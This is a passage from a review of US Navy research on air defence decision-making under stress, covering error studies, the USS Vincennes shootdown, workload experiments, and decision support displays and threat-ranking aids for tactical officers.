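Hutchins and colleagues report a mean of 14 errors "across six teams and four scenarios" but don't state whether it is per run or per team. Judging from their other figures, it is almost certainly per run. They recorded two wrong engagements, which made up 3 per cent of the errors they classed as loss of awareness. Allowing for rounding, there were between 57 and 80 such errors, most likely about 67. If 14 were the mean for each two-person team over all four scenarios, the six teams would have made 84 errors in total, and at least two-thirds would have been losses of awareness. That contradicts the researchers' report that most errors were failures to defend the ship or follow the rules of engagement.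 If 14 is the mean per run, the 24 runs produced about 336 errors, of which about a fifth were losses of awareness.

Experienced officers made a serious error roughly every 107 seconds, or about one per contact of interest. Even the best run had one every 2 minutes 47 seconds.

Some of these errors were less dramatic than their labels suggest. Wrong warnings made up 29 per cent of the loss-of-awareness errors, and most of them either had the wrong level of urgency or went to aircraft still in their own country's airspace, within 12 nautical miles of its coast. Both wrong engagements were against a Mirage F-1 fighter. One pair fired without identifying the aircraft, and another fired without first warning and illuminating it. The researchers counted the missing steps as the error and did not conclude that the officers should have held fire, so the 3 per cent does not measure how often crews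 shoot down harmless aircraft.

Other wrong actions, such as illuminating an aircraft inside its own airspace, accounted for 16 per cent. Incorrect reports, such as officers telling the battle group commander that they had taken actions when they had not, accounted for 7 per cent. The remaining 45 per cent were omissions, in which officers failed to attend to a contact, forgot whether they had warned it, or dismissed an aircraft because it had passed its closest point to the ship, although it could still have launched a missile.

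The experiment had no low-workload condition, which limits what it shows about workload. The pairs might have made many of the same errors with four contacts instead of twelve, because the evidence was ambiguous or because they had spent less than two hours on an unfamiliar simulator. The researchers attribute many of the failures to limited attention and working memory. This explanation fits the errors, but the researchers inferred it from them and did not separately measure the officers' spare attention or memory.

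### Failures to act and failures to understand

In these results, only about a fifth of the errors were losses of awareness, and most were failures to act. Taking action therefore appears to have been a bigger problem than assessing the situation, which at first sight contradicts the view that situation assessment is the hardest part of the job.

The scoring categories do not cleanly separate breaches of the rules of engagement from loss of awareness. Officers who failed to notice an important change in a track's movement or IFF reply were scored as breaking the rules, although this is a failure of awareness. The loss-of-awareness category also included warnings at the wrong level, which an officer who understood the aircraft perfectly might give after misremembering the rule.

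An officer may omit a warning because they didn't notice that the aircraft had crossed the warning distance, noticed but forgot, were occupied with another track, or decided that a warning was unnecessary. Only the first is clearly a failure of situation assessment, and only the last is a choice of response. In the other two cases, the officer understands the situation and knows what to do but doesn't do it. The 183 decisions from the Aegis interviews could not have revealed many such cases, because people recall decisions they made more readily than actions they intended but never took.

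The share of errors in the pilot sessions that concerned awareness can reasonably be put at either 42 or 56 per cent, depending on the scoring. Hutchins and Kowalski tallied 148 errors from expert observers' assessments of the teams. The largest category was "lost tactical picture", with 33. Adding slow detection of contacts (15), unverified tracks (6), unused sensor reports (5) and unused intelligence messages (3) gives 62 errors that mainly concern awareness, or 42 per cent. In another 21 cases, someone on the team passed on information and nobody acted on it. If the listener never took the information in, these were also failures of awareness, and the share rises to 56 per cent.

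Eighteen of the 33 cases in which crews lost track of events occurred in one scenario. How often this happens depends heavily on which events the researchers give them.

The baseline supports only the narrow conclusion that officers under load had trouble keeping several tasks going at once. Much of this trouble falls between understanding a situation and choosing a response. An aid that only clarified what an aircraft was doing would still leave officers to remember whether they had warned it.

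### USS Vincennes, July 1988

The best-known such failure occurred on 3 July 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. The crew had to identify the approaching aircraft while their ship was in a gun battle with Iranian naval forces on the surface.

Five people in the combat information center, each at a separate display, reported that the airliner was descending. The ship's data tapes later showed that it had been climbing steadily. A descending aircraft looked more like an attacker, and the captain had less than four minutes to decide.

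Hutchins and colleagues attribute the mistake partly to the displays, which gave no history of the aircraft's altitude. During a battle, a person who misremembers the earlier altitude, or doesn't compare it with the current one, can easily misreport whether the aircraft is climbing or descending.

Memory alone is a poor explanation for five people making the same error. If each independently had a one in ten chance of misreading the altitude, all five would misread it only once in 100,000 cases. Something must have linked their reports. One person may have announced a descent and influenced what the others thought they saw, or they may all have expected an attacker to descend. Several operators could also have read the altitude of a different aircraft after mixing up track numbers, one of the errors Morrison and colleagues found in simulations.

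The Navy's investigators, whom Hutchins and colleagues quote, thought that stress and fixation on the task might largely explain the mistake, and that people had perhaps unconsciously distorted the data. A panel of five psychologists told Congress that predictable failings of judgement under intense stress, made worse by complex technology, had clearly contributed. In both explanations, expectation and stress played a part as well as memory.

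Time pressure connects these explanations. In 1990, William Gruner argued that the officers could not have decided better because they had no time to confirm or rule out uncertain information. With another few minutes, someone might have read the altitude twice and found that it was increasing. The case shows that a crew with good sensor data can still make a fatal mistake when it has no time to check its own reports. It is weak evidence about how many tracks a crew can handle, since the mistake concerned just one.

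### Experiments that changed the load

To measure the effect of workload itself, researchers need to give the same people easier and harder versions of the task. The Navy's programme included one such experiment, which the research company Alphatech designed to test team training. Lonnie Green, a naval officer who took part in the experiment, analysed the data in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (1994) and found that the harder scenarios had no significant effect.

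Five-person teams at two Navy schools ran simulated Aegis air defence scenarios in low-stress and high-stress versions, before and after training. The high-stress versions had a heavier workload and more ambiguity. Trained observers rated each team's performance from 1 to 7. Some teams trained to spot signs of stress in one another, offer help and anticipate what colleagues needed to know. Others had the same training, and their tactical action officer also summarised the situation every three minutes. A control group had neither.

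The control teams' average score barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.58. The average rose from 3.56 to 4.28 for teams with the basic training, and from 4.69 to 5.52 for teams that also had the regular summaries. Training had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.011), but the stress level did not (p = 0.40).

This is weak evidence that load doesn't matter. The analysis covered only 24 runs after training. A rough calculation from Green's figures puts the difference between low-stress and high-stress runs at about 0.25 points, with a margin of error of about 0.6 points. The data are therefore consistent with a real difference of 0.8 points, as large as the gain in the group with the fuller training. Observers may also have marked teams more generously in the difficult scenarios because they could see how hard the task was. Because workload and ambiguity rose together, even a clear effect would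 not have shown which was responsible.

Green suspected that no laboratory could reproduce the stress of being at sea. He added that one unidentified, uncooperative aircraft could worry a ship's company as much as five aircraft and half a dozen vessels. If so, adding contacts is a poor way to make a scenario stressful, although it may still take up more of an officer's time.

Military laboratories have varied the number of targets on operators' screens since the early years of radar air defence, including in simulations of radar aircraft. Sinaiko and Shpiner (1960) included target load as a factor in air defence experiments at the University of Illinois. Performance in laboratory command-and-control tasks tends to fall as targets are added or the pace increases, as it did among the Tomahawk operators who supervised 16 missiles. The thresholds from the early work are of little use today because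 operators then did much of the tracking by hand, which computers now do, and people in these laboratories usually had one job, whereas a tactical action officer has many.

Crews can also learn to cope with a heavier load. *The Systems Research Laboratory's Air Defense Experiments* describes what the RAND Corporation learned from exercises with air defence crews between 1952 and 1954. The experiments led to a training programme based on the idea that a complex system performs well only if the people in it are free to adapt how they use its resources. A crew that learns which tracks it can safely ignore will defend the area just as well while processing a smaller share of them, so a researcher who measured only the share processed would record a decline in performance.

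Computer models are a cheaper way to vary the load, but they cannot replace studies of real crews. Calfee and Rowe's simulation has a setting for the number of contacts, which they kept at medium in most or all of their tests, but they did vary fatigue. Moving the simulated officer in charge of the force's air defence from one extreme of fatigue to the other changed the error rate by 67 per cent but the time taken per task by only 4 per cent. If real officers behave in the same way, a tired crew could work at close to its usual pace while making many more mistakes, and a supervisor who monitored only speed would miss the problem. The result depends on what the designers built into the model after interviewing experts, so it is a hypothesis to test on real crews.

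### Late decisions against a bomber raid

The Navy had also studied officers in all-out war, where the main question is how soon to commit forces. *Communication Interrupt Effects on Tactical Decisions* (Feher, Callan and colleagues, 1990) summarises four simulation experiments, each with 12 to 32 experienced naval officers. The officers defended two aircraft carriers and their escorts against a large raid by missile-carrying bombers. They had to decide when to launch F-14D interceptors, which need time to reach the bombers before the bombers are close enough to fire. Each run compressed two hours of battle into 50 minutes.

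In the first experiment, officers made a single decision to launch all their interceptors. Although they had complete and accurate tactical information throughout, they typically launched too late for the most effective interception. They may have been unsure what the information meant, or they may have understood it but hesitated to commit all their interceptors at once. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

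The next two experiments cut the data link and voice circuits at set intervals, as jamming or equipment failure might. In one, communications were down half the time. In the other, they were down for none, one-third or two-thirds of the time, depending on the run, and the researchers also added false reports. The breaks delayed launches significantly during the first 30 minutes. The delays did not increase steadily with lost communication. They were more marked with breaks of one-third and two-thirds than with breaks of one-half, though this comparison is loose because the one-half figure comes from the experiment without false reports. Neither the false reports nor a delay of three to five minutes in written messages had a significant effect of its own.

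In the fourth experiment, pairs of airborne battle managers, officers who direct fighters from E-2C early-warning radar aircraft, shared the defence. Feher and colleagues report the proportion of interceptors launched by minute 60 of the battle.

| Raid | Communications | Interceptors launched by minute 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly between the two sectors | Uninterrupted | 83% |
| 60% in one sector, 40% in the other | Interrupted between the two officers | 67% |
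| 60% in one sector, 40% in the other | Interrupted between each officer and their superior | 62% |

The researchers conclude that a complex situation compounds the effect of lost information. This is plausible, but these three figures don't establish it, because the raid and the communications changed together. To separate the effects, they would also need figures for an uneven raid with full communications and an even raid with interrupted communications.

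During the breaks, most officers concentrated on a single map display, even when it was out of date, and neglected other sources. They tended to delay launching until the threat was visible on radar. Most didn't realise how much the lost information was harming their performance, so they made little attempt to compensate, and they went on delaying after several runs with similar results. The paired officers rarely coordinated, even when the uneven raid gave them a good reason to share aircraft.

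Those findings are a reason not to rely on officers' own reports of how well they are coping. An officer who doesn't know that information is missing has no reason to feel overloaded. A display that shows little activity could even make the situation seem under control.

The experiments varied the flow of information and the shape of the raid, but not the number of bombers, so they don't show how performance changes with raid size. They do show that a crew can identify everything correctly and still lose a battle through delay, for example if an officer has the right targets and the right plan but commits interceptors ten minutes late.

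### Drones and missiles in the same raid

All these experiments predate the mixed attacks by drones and cruise missiles that Navy crews have faced in the Red Sea since 2023. Such raids differ from ordinary traffic because many contacts can appear at once. A crew that could handle the same number spread over half an hour may fall behind immediately.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a ship's radar detects twelve contacts at once. Eleven are drones flying at 100 knots, and one is a cruise missile flying at 500. An officer who needs 40 seconds for each contact takes eight minutes to deal with all of them. A drone covers about 13 nautical miles in that time, and the missile would cover 67. An officer who takes the contacts in random order finishes with the missile after 260 seconds on average, when it has come 36 miles closer.

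The officer could instead glance at every contact for five seconds, pick out the fastest and deal with it first. This takes 100 seconds, during which the missile covers 14 miles. The quick look delays the work on the drones by a minute, but each drone travels less than two miles in that time. Under heavy load, choosing which contact to examine first can matter more than examining each one well. A display that showed the contacts' speeds together would save most of the minute the officer spends finding the missile.

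## Displays that organise information and leave the decision to the crew

The Navy's TADMUS researchers built a prototype display to save officers this kind of searching, along with much of the remembering and mental arithmetic. They called it the decision support system and designed it for a cruiser's commanding officer and tactical action officer, the pair whose errors they had counted in the baseline experiment. The display reorganised information already in the ship's systems and showed most of it as graphs. The two officers still decided what each aircraft was doing and how to respond.

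The researchers tested a first version with eight teams of officers, then revised it. The revised version, DSS-2, had its own map and filled two touch screens. In their 1996 paper, Morrison and colleagues describe DSS-2 but report the test of the first version. A footnote explains the difference, and readers who miss it may credit the results to DSS-2.

### Why the designers did not automate the decision

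*Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, 1996) gives the designers' reasons for rejecting a display that simply told officers when to fire. It distinguishes between command displays, which give an instruction without reasons, and status displays, which show the evidence. An officer who sees the instruction "engage" will want to list the reasons for firing before obeying, because the target could be an airliner. Reasoning backwards from the instruction to the evidence can use up the time the instruction was supposed to save. The paper also cites research by Andre and Wickens in which people with status displays understood the state of a system more accurately.

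In *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, Rummel (1995) showed early designs to experienced commanding officers and tactical action officers. According to Hutchins and colleagues, officers in such studies wanted access to the raw data when deciding whether to engage. The designers therefore made the data available for every contact and did not let the software hide any tracks.

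The designers concentrated on situation assessment because assessments outnumbered choices of action in the Aegis interviews, which is a weak reason on its own. The baseline experiment gave them a second reason to build an aid, but most of the errors it recorded were failures to act. The response manager, one of the main windows, deals with those failures and has little to do with assessment.

The display also automated more of the officers' analysis than the designers' account suggests. It labelled each track as a threat or a non-threat and ranked the tracks by priority. On the four-stage scale of Parasuraman and colleagues, this is a high level of automation at the analysis stage, even though the software did not choose actions. After the test, officers asked to be able to override the labels and rankings.

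### The windows and the errors they were meant to prevent

The aircraft from the earlier example shows how the windows work. It has descended from 14,000 to 10,000 feet in the past minute and is now 33 nautical miles from the ship, flying at 360 knots and not answering the radio.

The **track profile** plots the aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship and replays its past path whenever an officer selects it. The officer sees a line sloping down towards the ship and does not have to remember the earlier altitude of 14,000 feet. Hutchins and colleagues describe this as replacing a logical operation (recall the old altitude, then subtract the new one) with a perceptual one. The window also outlines the area within which each side could hit the other. If the aircraft could launch a missile from 25 miles, the officer sees that the aircraft is eight miles short of that point, or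 80 seconds away at its present speed. Without the outline, the officer would have to remember the missile's range or ask a colleague.

An altitude graph shows steep descents more clearly than gradual ones. The early design that Rummel presented to officers plotted 40,000 feet of altitude against 12 minutes of time. On that scale, a descent of 4,000 feet in a minute crosses a tenth of the graph's height in a twelfth of its width, which is easy to see. A descent of 500 feet in a minute crosses only one-eightieth of the height, and a busy officer could miss it. A graph also can't correct a mistake about which track is which. If the Vincennes operators did read the altitude of a different aircraft, a history graph of that aircraft would have shown them a convincing descent.

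The **track summary** gives the selected track's current bearing, range, course, speed and altitude as labelled, aligned figures. The designers meant it to stop officers misreading or misremembering these values under pressure. In DSS-2 they added an arrow that shows whether altitude is rising, steady or falling, which would help officers notice slow descents that are hard to see on a graph.

The response manager helps crews remember actions by listing the steps in the ship's standing orders, such as querying the aircraft, warning it, illuminating it and preparing weapons. Beside each step, a bar on a distance scale shows the distances at which the crew can usefully take it, and a pointer marks the aircraft's current distance. For example, if the orders call for a warning between 30 and 20 miles, the pointer might reach that bar in 30 seconds, and the crew would then have 100 seconds to give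 the warning. An officer who has been dealing with another track can quickly see what is due or overdue. Hutchins and colleagues acknowledge that the window combines a command display with a status display, and they did not want it to give officers a "checklist mentality".

The **basis for assessment** window is for cases in which the evidence conflicts and officers have to build a story. The officer picks a hypothesis (threat, non-threat or unknown) and sees the evidence for it, the evidence against it and the assumptions it requires. For the example aircraft, the descent, heading and silence would count as evidence of a threat, and the earlier climb into full view would count as evidence against one. One assumption would be that the aircraft is carrying a weapon, which a friendly pilot might be able to check by flying close to it.

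The designers hoped this window would stop officers from clinging to their first assessment. An earlier study offered some support, having found less of this bias among Army intelligence analysts when displays made uncertainty about enemy positions explicit. But the window can list only the assumptions its designers thought of. It would have helped the Gettysburg's captain if it had listed "the IFF system is working" among the assumptions behind treating the jets as hostile, but it could have made his mistake more likely if it had listed only the missing replies as evidence.

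The response manager and the assessment window cover only the selected track, so an officer focused on one aircraft could still neglect another. The **priority list and alerts** were meant to prevent this. The list ranks all the tracks and shows the next action due and the latest alert for each. In DSS-2 it became a row of buttons with the highest priority on the left. The buttons move when the ranking changes, which attracts the officer's attention. Each button also shows how long ago an alert occurred instead of the clock time, so the officer doesn't have to calculate it.

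The tested version had one more window, the **comparison to norms**. Coloured squares showed whether eight features of a track, such as its radar emissions, fitted the typical values for a threat. The designers built it for feature matching, the officers' usual strategy in the Aegis interviews. Officers disliked it and did not use it as intended, so the designers dropped it. Experienced officers may match patterns so quickly that they do not need a chart of the match. They did value being able to point at a square and read what the electronic warfare operator knew about the aircraft's radar without having to ask.

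### The test with eight teams

Morrison and colleagues tested the first version in the laboratory they had used for the baseline experiment. Eight expert teams took part, each led by a commanding officer and a tactical action officer. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous tracks and little time. Each team practised on two scenarios and then ran four more, two with the new display and two with only simulations of the existing displays. The researchers varied the order between teams so that practice and fatigue would not favour either condition.

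At set points in each run, the researchers asked the officers which tracks were of greatest tactical interest and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. Other experts scored whether the teams warned aircraft, illuminated them and took defensive measures at the right times. The researchers also counted and classified what people said on the voice circuits.

| Measure | Result with the new display |
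|---|---|
| Critical contacts named early in the run | More (p < 0.05) |
| Critical contacts named midway | More (p < 0.05) |
| Critical contacts named late | About the same |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | More (p < 0.05) |
| Aircraft warned or illuminated | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Fewer (p < 0.05) |
| Share of talk about critical contacts | Slightly higher, but not significantly |

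The officers rated the display's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7 and its usability at 4.16 out of 5. They found the windows that gave a quick look at a track easier to use than those that were mostly text.

The pattern of results would make sense if the new display helps mainly by revealing dangerous tracks sooner, since late in a run they may become obvious on any display. A crew that recognises a threat earlier has more ways to respond and more time to prepare its defences.

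The teams' conversations also suggest that the display itself helped. About a fifth of all messages were requests or corrections to clear up confusion about a track. When teams had the new display, fewer of these messages concerned speed, altitude or radar emissions, all of which it showed. Questions about where a track was on the map were as common as before, and the tested version had no map. If the officers had only been trying harder because they had a new tool, questions about map position would probably have fallen too.

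### Weaknesses of the evidence

Some of these results are fragile because the study had only eight teams. For the drop in exchanges of sensor data, Morrison and colleagues report a test statistic of 2.16, just above the 2.13 needed for significance with 16 independent pairs of measurements. They probably got 16 pairs by using two from each team, but two pairs from the same officers are not independent. Averaging each team's runs to get one pair per team would raise the threshold to 2.36. It would also change the test statistic, so it is unclear whether the drop would still be significant.

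The researchers made at least 13 comparisons across the probes, actions and messages. On average, chance alone would make fewer than one of these significant. Four were significant, so chance is unlikely to explain them all. The paper shows the sizes of the differences only as bars on graphs, which makes it hard to judge how much they would matter in a fight.

The designers also ran the test. The officers knew which display was new, and the paper does not report whether the experts who scored their actions knew too. The experts used a modified version of an index of air defence teamwork. Three years later, Johnston, Paris and Smith wrote in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that getting raters to agree on that index had been a major challenge. This weakens the finding on defensive actions, which is otherwise the best evidence that the display changed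 what crews did as well as what they noticed.

The unchanged number of warnings is disappointing, because officers in the baseline experiment had performed only half the actions that the rules of engagement required. Several experts argued that warnings were a poor measure, since a commander who understands that an aircraft is harmless may rightly avoid provoking its pilot. This is reasonable, but it means that the number of warnings cannot count against the display, because an increase would be taken as better compliance with the rules and a decrease as better understanding.

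A simpler explanation is that the tested display did not help officers keep track of their warnings. The papers on its design describe colours in the response manager that mark which actions the crew has taken. But in explaining their results, Morrison and colleagues write that the display did not show the status of actions or how tracks responded to warnings, and they recommend adding this information. If that is right, the tested version lacked the feature most likely to prevent forgotten warnings, which would explain why officers kept asking one another about them.

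The display also received cleaner information than it would at sea. Hutchins and colleagues explain that the simulator fed tactical data directly into it, whereas on a ship the data would come from sensors. Part of the benefit may have come from having complete data in one place, whatever the layout. A graph drawn from intermittent radar contacts could have gaps or false jumps, and officers might trust it more than a list of the same doubtful figures.

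Nobody knows which windows produced the benefit. Morrison and colleagues say they lacked the resources to test the windows separately. In a later paper on the same display, *Eye Tracking in Tactical Decision Making Environments*, Morrison, Marshall and colleagues (1997) add that removing windows one at a time would destroy the links between them, and that experts are good at compensating for a poor display. Both problems are real, but without such tests a designer with limited screen space can't tell which windows to keep. Morrison and colleagues dropped the comparison to norms, for example, because officers disliked it, although they credit that window with reducing questions about radar emissions, one of the clearest changes in the conversations.

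### The claim of lower workload

The abstract of the 1996 paper states that the display contributed to "greater confidence, lower workload, and more effective performance", but the paper reports no measurement of confidence or workload. The researchers used no NASA-TLX ratings or secondary task, and their questionnaire results cover only usefulness and usability. Hutchins and colleagues had predicted that the display would reduce workload by doing some of the processing, relieving memory and guiding attention. The abstract presents that prediction as if the test had confirmed it. *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays*, a 1998 book chapter by Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, repeats the claim in its abstract and adds that much work remains on how to design such systems and train people to use them.

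The drop in conversation is at best indirect evidence. Officers may have talked less because they had less to ask, or because they were busy reading a new screen. Less talk can also make errors harder to catch. The rest of the team did not have the display, and when an officer says an altitude aloud, someone else has a chance to notice that it is wrong.

The abstract also overstates the drop. It refers to significantly fewer communications to clarify the tactical situation, but the paper's significant result is for exchanges of sensor data. The researchers found no difference in the overall proportion of messages that were clarifications. Only the mix of topics changed, and they report no significance test for that change.

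In the eye-tracking study, seven officers used the display in one scenario with few tracks and tasks and in another with many. They looked at it about 5.5 times a minute in both, but for somewhat longer each time in the busier one. Differences between officers also grew, so some relied on it much more than others when they were busy. But all the runs included the display, so the study can't show whether it reduced workload or helped more as workload rose.

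The eye-tracking data also cast doubt on the main test's estimate of how much officers used the display. Observers in that test checked once a minute and judged that officers were attending to the display 66 per cent of the time. In the eye-tracking study, the graph of time spent looking at the display only goes up to 30 per cent. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different scenarios and electrical interference complicated the eye-tracking data. Still, an observer who sees repeated glances at a screen could easily overestimate how long the officer spends reading it.

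### The second version and the student trial

DSS-2 incorporated many of the officers' suggestions. The most important was the built-in map, since in the first version an officer had to find a track on one screen and study it on another. *A benchmark usability study of the tactical decision making under stress decision support system* (Schmorrow, 1998) then tested whether people could operate the new version. Participants did tasks such as finding a numbered track and deciding whether it was close enough to launch a weapon. The usability targets were a 90 per cent success rate and ratings of at least "somewhat easy" and "somewhat satisfied".

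DSS-2 missed the first two targets and met the third. All participants said they enjoyed working with it and thought it would be a significant step forward. People can evidently like a display they find hard to use, so the high ratings in the 1996 test are weak evidence of improved performance. Schmorrow's study covered only the handling of the display, and the participants might have done better with more training.

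Johnston and colleagues designed the programme's last experiment to measure workload. They planned to run it with experienced officers on the Navy's course for department heads, who run a ship's main divisions. Eight six-person teams would have the display and special training in decision making and teamwork, and eight others would have neither. Each team would go through four 30-minute scenarios set in the Persian Gulf and fill in the NASA-TLX after each one. The researchers would also track the eyes of the tactical action officers who had the display and estimate their mental effort from changes in pupil size.

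This design could test the whole package, but it could not separate the display's effect from the training's. Teams with the package also spent two days on the experiment instead of one. Five teams had used the display without the training in 1998, but mainly to help the researchers refine their procedures. Only four teams had completed the experiment when Johnston and colleagues described it in 1999, and their paper gives no results.

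The display was still a prototype when Schmorrow wrote, and the Navy planned to test it formally aboard a ship in 1999. None of these studies reports its use on an operational ship. Hines (1998), in *Decision Aids in Airborne Command and Control Platforms*, proposed adapting the display for the E-2C radar aircraft. He also wanted three-dimensional displays, which he thought would help crews grasp altitude and manoeuvres quickly, but he ran no experiment of his own. The designers of DSS-2 had kept a flat map as the standard view, with a three-dimensional one as an option, because officers can locate a track on a flat map faster and more precisely. The argument for three-dimensional displays is strongest when crews need to understand the general shape of an encounter, while the argument for flat maps is strongest when they need to find one aircraft among many.

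### How a list of responses affects the choice

The designers wanted to leave decisions to the officers, but a display can influence a decision without making it. *The Impact of a Response Management Tool on Air Warfare Tactical Decision Making* (St. John, 1998) tested whether the response manager had this effect. Sixteen naval officers looked at printed images of eight air defence situations for up to 15 seconds each and said what they would order. Five of the aircraft were probably commercial and three were probably hostile.

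Every officer saw the situations with three kinds of response list. The first was general and ran from monitoring an aircraft to engaging it. The second was tailored to the aircraft, so for a probable airliner it showed only the five mildest responses. The third showed all the responses but used colour to mark the ones that suited the aircraft. St. John told the officers that the lists were only suggestions and that they could order anything or nothing.

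The lists still changed what the officers ordered (p < 0.001). The effect was clear for the probably commercial aircraft, where officers who saw only mild responses tended to keep to them. The effect for the probably hostile aircraft was not significant in this experiment, although an earlier experiment had found an effect for both. The lists influenced officers who had served as tactical action officers or commanding officers as much as they influenced the others.

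Under a simple version of Klein's recognition model, the tailored lists should have had no effect, because an expert who recognises a situation also recalls the response. St. John also asked the officers to rate how threatening each aircraft was, and the lists did not change those ratings. The lists therefore seem to have affected which responses the officers considered, but not how they understood the aircraft. The officers viewed still images and had no other tracks to watch, so they were under less pressure than a crew in combat. A busier crew might rely on the lists more.

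Tailored lists save reading time, but they depend on the software identifying the aircraft correctly. If the software mistakes an attacker for an airliner and shows only the five mild responses, an officer could recognise that the aircraft is dangerous and still choose too weak a response. The coloured list may be safer, because officers who used it gave orders much like those they gave with the general list. But this also means the colours did little to steer them towards the recommended responses.

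## Aids that identify aircraft and rank threats

Some aids identify aircraft for the crew. They combine the evidence about each track into a label such as "hostile", or into a threat score, and then rank the tracks by danger. The Navy prototype did both, but Liebhaber and Feher, in *Air Threat Assessment*, report that its ranking method was too simple. They describe a series of studies of how Navy officers judge threats, which researchers used to design a better ranking method.

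### From cues to a score

The simplest method is a weighted sum, like the one in Calfee and Rowe's simulation. The aid gives each cue a score *s* from 0 (typical of a harmless aircraft) to 1 (typical of an attacker), multiplies it by a weight *w* that reflects the cue's importance, and adds the results to get the threat score, *T* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + ….

The table applies this to the aircraft from the earlier examples, with invented weights and scores. One minute after the first look, the aircraft has descended and reached the edge of the corridor that airliners follow.

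| Cue | Weight | First look | Points | One minute later | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | 25 | No reply (0.6) | 15 | No reply (0.6) | 15 |
| Altitude | 20 | 14,000 feet, climbing (0.3) | 6 | 10,000 feet, descending (0.8) | 16 |
| Air corridor | 20 | Inside (0) | 0 | At the edge (0.5) | 10 |
| Course | 15 | Towards the ship (0.8) | 12 | Towards the ship (0.8) | 12 |
| Speed | 10 | 420 knots (0.4) | 4 | 360 knots (0.3) | 3 |
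| Emissions | 10 | None detected (0.2) | 2 | Radar of a type that military and civil aircraft carry (0.5) | 5 |
| Total | 100 | | 39 | | 61 |

If totals below 40 count as low threats and totals of 70 or more as high, the aircraft has gone from low to medium. The aid recalculates the total whenever new data arrive and then re-sorts its list. A track can drop down the list without changing if another track becomes more dangerous.

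A weighted sum handles decisive evidence badly. Suppose the aircraft now switches on a fire-control radar, which aims weapons. Its emissions score rises to 1 and its total to 66, which is still medium. If it sends a valid friendly reply instead, its identification score falls to 0 and its total to 46, which is also medium. An officer would treat the radar as an emergency and the reply as near-conclusive evidence that the aircraft is friendly.

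Designers can add rules that override the total, but a bad rule can do more harm than a bad weight. If a missing IFF reply had been enough to make a track a high threat, the Gettysburg's faulty IFF system could have pushed friendly jets to the top of the list.

### The cues that Navy officers use

The officers and other personnel in the Navy studies had spent an average of three and a half years at sea in Aegis air defence roles. Liebhaber and Feher list 18 cues that these participants used, although a participant typically looked at only 6 to 13 for any one aircraft. The researchers weighted each cue by how often and how early participants used it. The six most important, in order, were the aircraft's origin, its IFF reply, intelligence reports, altitude, distance from an air corridor, and radar emissions. Speed and course were not in the top six, though both were among Calfee and Rowe's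 six cues.

Participants seemed to decide early what type of aircraft they were assessing. That choice, which the researchers call a template, determined which cues they checked, what values they expected and their initial threat rating. They then adjusted the rating as they checked each cue. Near a coast, for example, a speed of 250 knots added 0.2 to a rating on a scale from 1 to 7, and 500 knots added 1.8. If the adjustment rises evenly between those speeds, the example aircraft's 360 knots would add about 0.9.

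Liebhaber and Feher found no sign that participants abandoned their initial template for another when the data didn't fit. In about 36 per cent of such cases, participants explained the conflict, for example by giving a plausible reason for the aircraft's behaviour. A single unexpected value in one of the top six cues could still change the threat rating, so an officer might become more worried about an aircraft while still believing it was an airliner.

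Liebhaber and Feher doubt that participants simply added up the evidence, because those who examined more cues did not give higher ratings. This argument is weak because some cues lower a rating, so the number of cues examined would not predict the rating even if participants added and subtracted as the algorithm does.

The resulting algorithm always checks the top six cues, and checks others only if one of the six has an unexpected value. Its ratings correlated with those of 17 experienced participants at *r* = 0.708 (p = 0.022). These values are consistent with a comparison of only ten ratings, presumably of ten aircraft. With so few ratings, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.93.

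An algorithm can agree with officers and still be wrong. If it copies the way officers reason, it may also copy their reluctance to abandon a first guess. To test its accuracy, researchers would need to count its misses and false alarms on aircraft whose true intentions they knew.

Officers told Liebhaber and Feher that a numerical threat rating would seem more precise than the evidence justified, so they proposed the words "high", "medium" and "low", with a graph of how the rating had changed. Their display also gives each cue a bar, on one side if it raises the rating and on the other if it lowers it. The bars add to the Navy prototype's list of evidence by showing how much each item counts. An officer who knew that the IFF system was unreliable could see how much of a rating came from the missing reply and discount that part.

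### When most hostile labels are wrong

Even an accurate aid's warnings can be mostly wrong if real threats are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 tracks are hostile, and that an aid catches 95 per cent of hostile tracks but also labels 3 per cent of harmless ones hostile. It correctly labels 19 of the hostile tracks, but also labels about 29 of the 980 harmless tracks hostile. Only 19 of its 48 hostile labels, or about 40 per cent, are right.

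The share of hostile labels that are right is *ph*/(*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the proportion of tracks that are hostile, *h* is the proportion of hostile tracks the aid catches, and *f* is its false-alarm rate. If half the tracks are hostile, as might happen in a raid, the same aid's hostile labels are right 97 per cent of the time. A crew that learned to trust the aid in raid exercises would trust it far too much in ordinary traffic. To make 90 per cent of hostile labels right in ordinary traffic, designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 3 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

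A hostile label that is right 39 per cent of the time is still a good reason to check the track, because without the label the chance that the track is hostile is 2 per cent. If the officer who checks it is as accurate as the aid, 95 per cent of the tracks that both call hostile will be hostile. But this assumes that the officer and the aid make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the same missing IFF reply, the officer's agreement adds very little evidence that the track is hostile.

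The checks also take time. With 150 aircraft on the screen, which was not unusual in the Persian Gulf, the aid would label about seven hostile, four or five of them wrongly. Checking all seven at 40 seconds each would take an officer nearly five minutes, and an aircraft at 500 knots covers about 40 nautical miles in that time. A busy officer who accepts some labels unchecked may be making a reasonable choice about which risk to take.

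### Fading the less threatening tracks

An aid can also use its scores to make some tracks less conspicuous. St John, Smallman and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* with 27 experienced US Navy users, who watched a crowded airspace in a realistic simulation and took defensive action against significant threats. An algorithm continuously assessed the aircraft and dimmed the symbols of those it rated less threatening.

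Users responded to threatening aircraft 25 per cent faster with dimming than without it. If that means a quarter less time, a 40-second response would take 30 seconds, and an aircraft at 500 knots would travel 1.4 nautical miles less before the user responded. The benefit was greatest for threats towards the edges of the display. Of the 27 users, 25 preferred the version with dimming.

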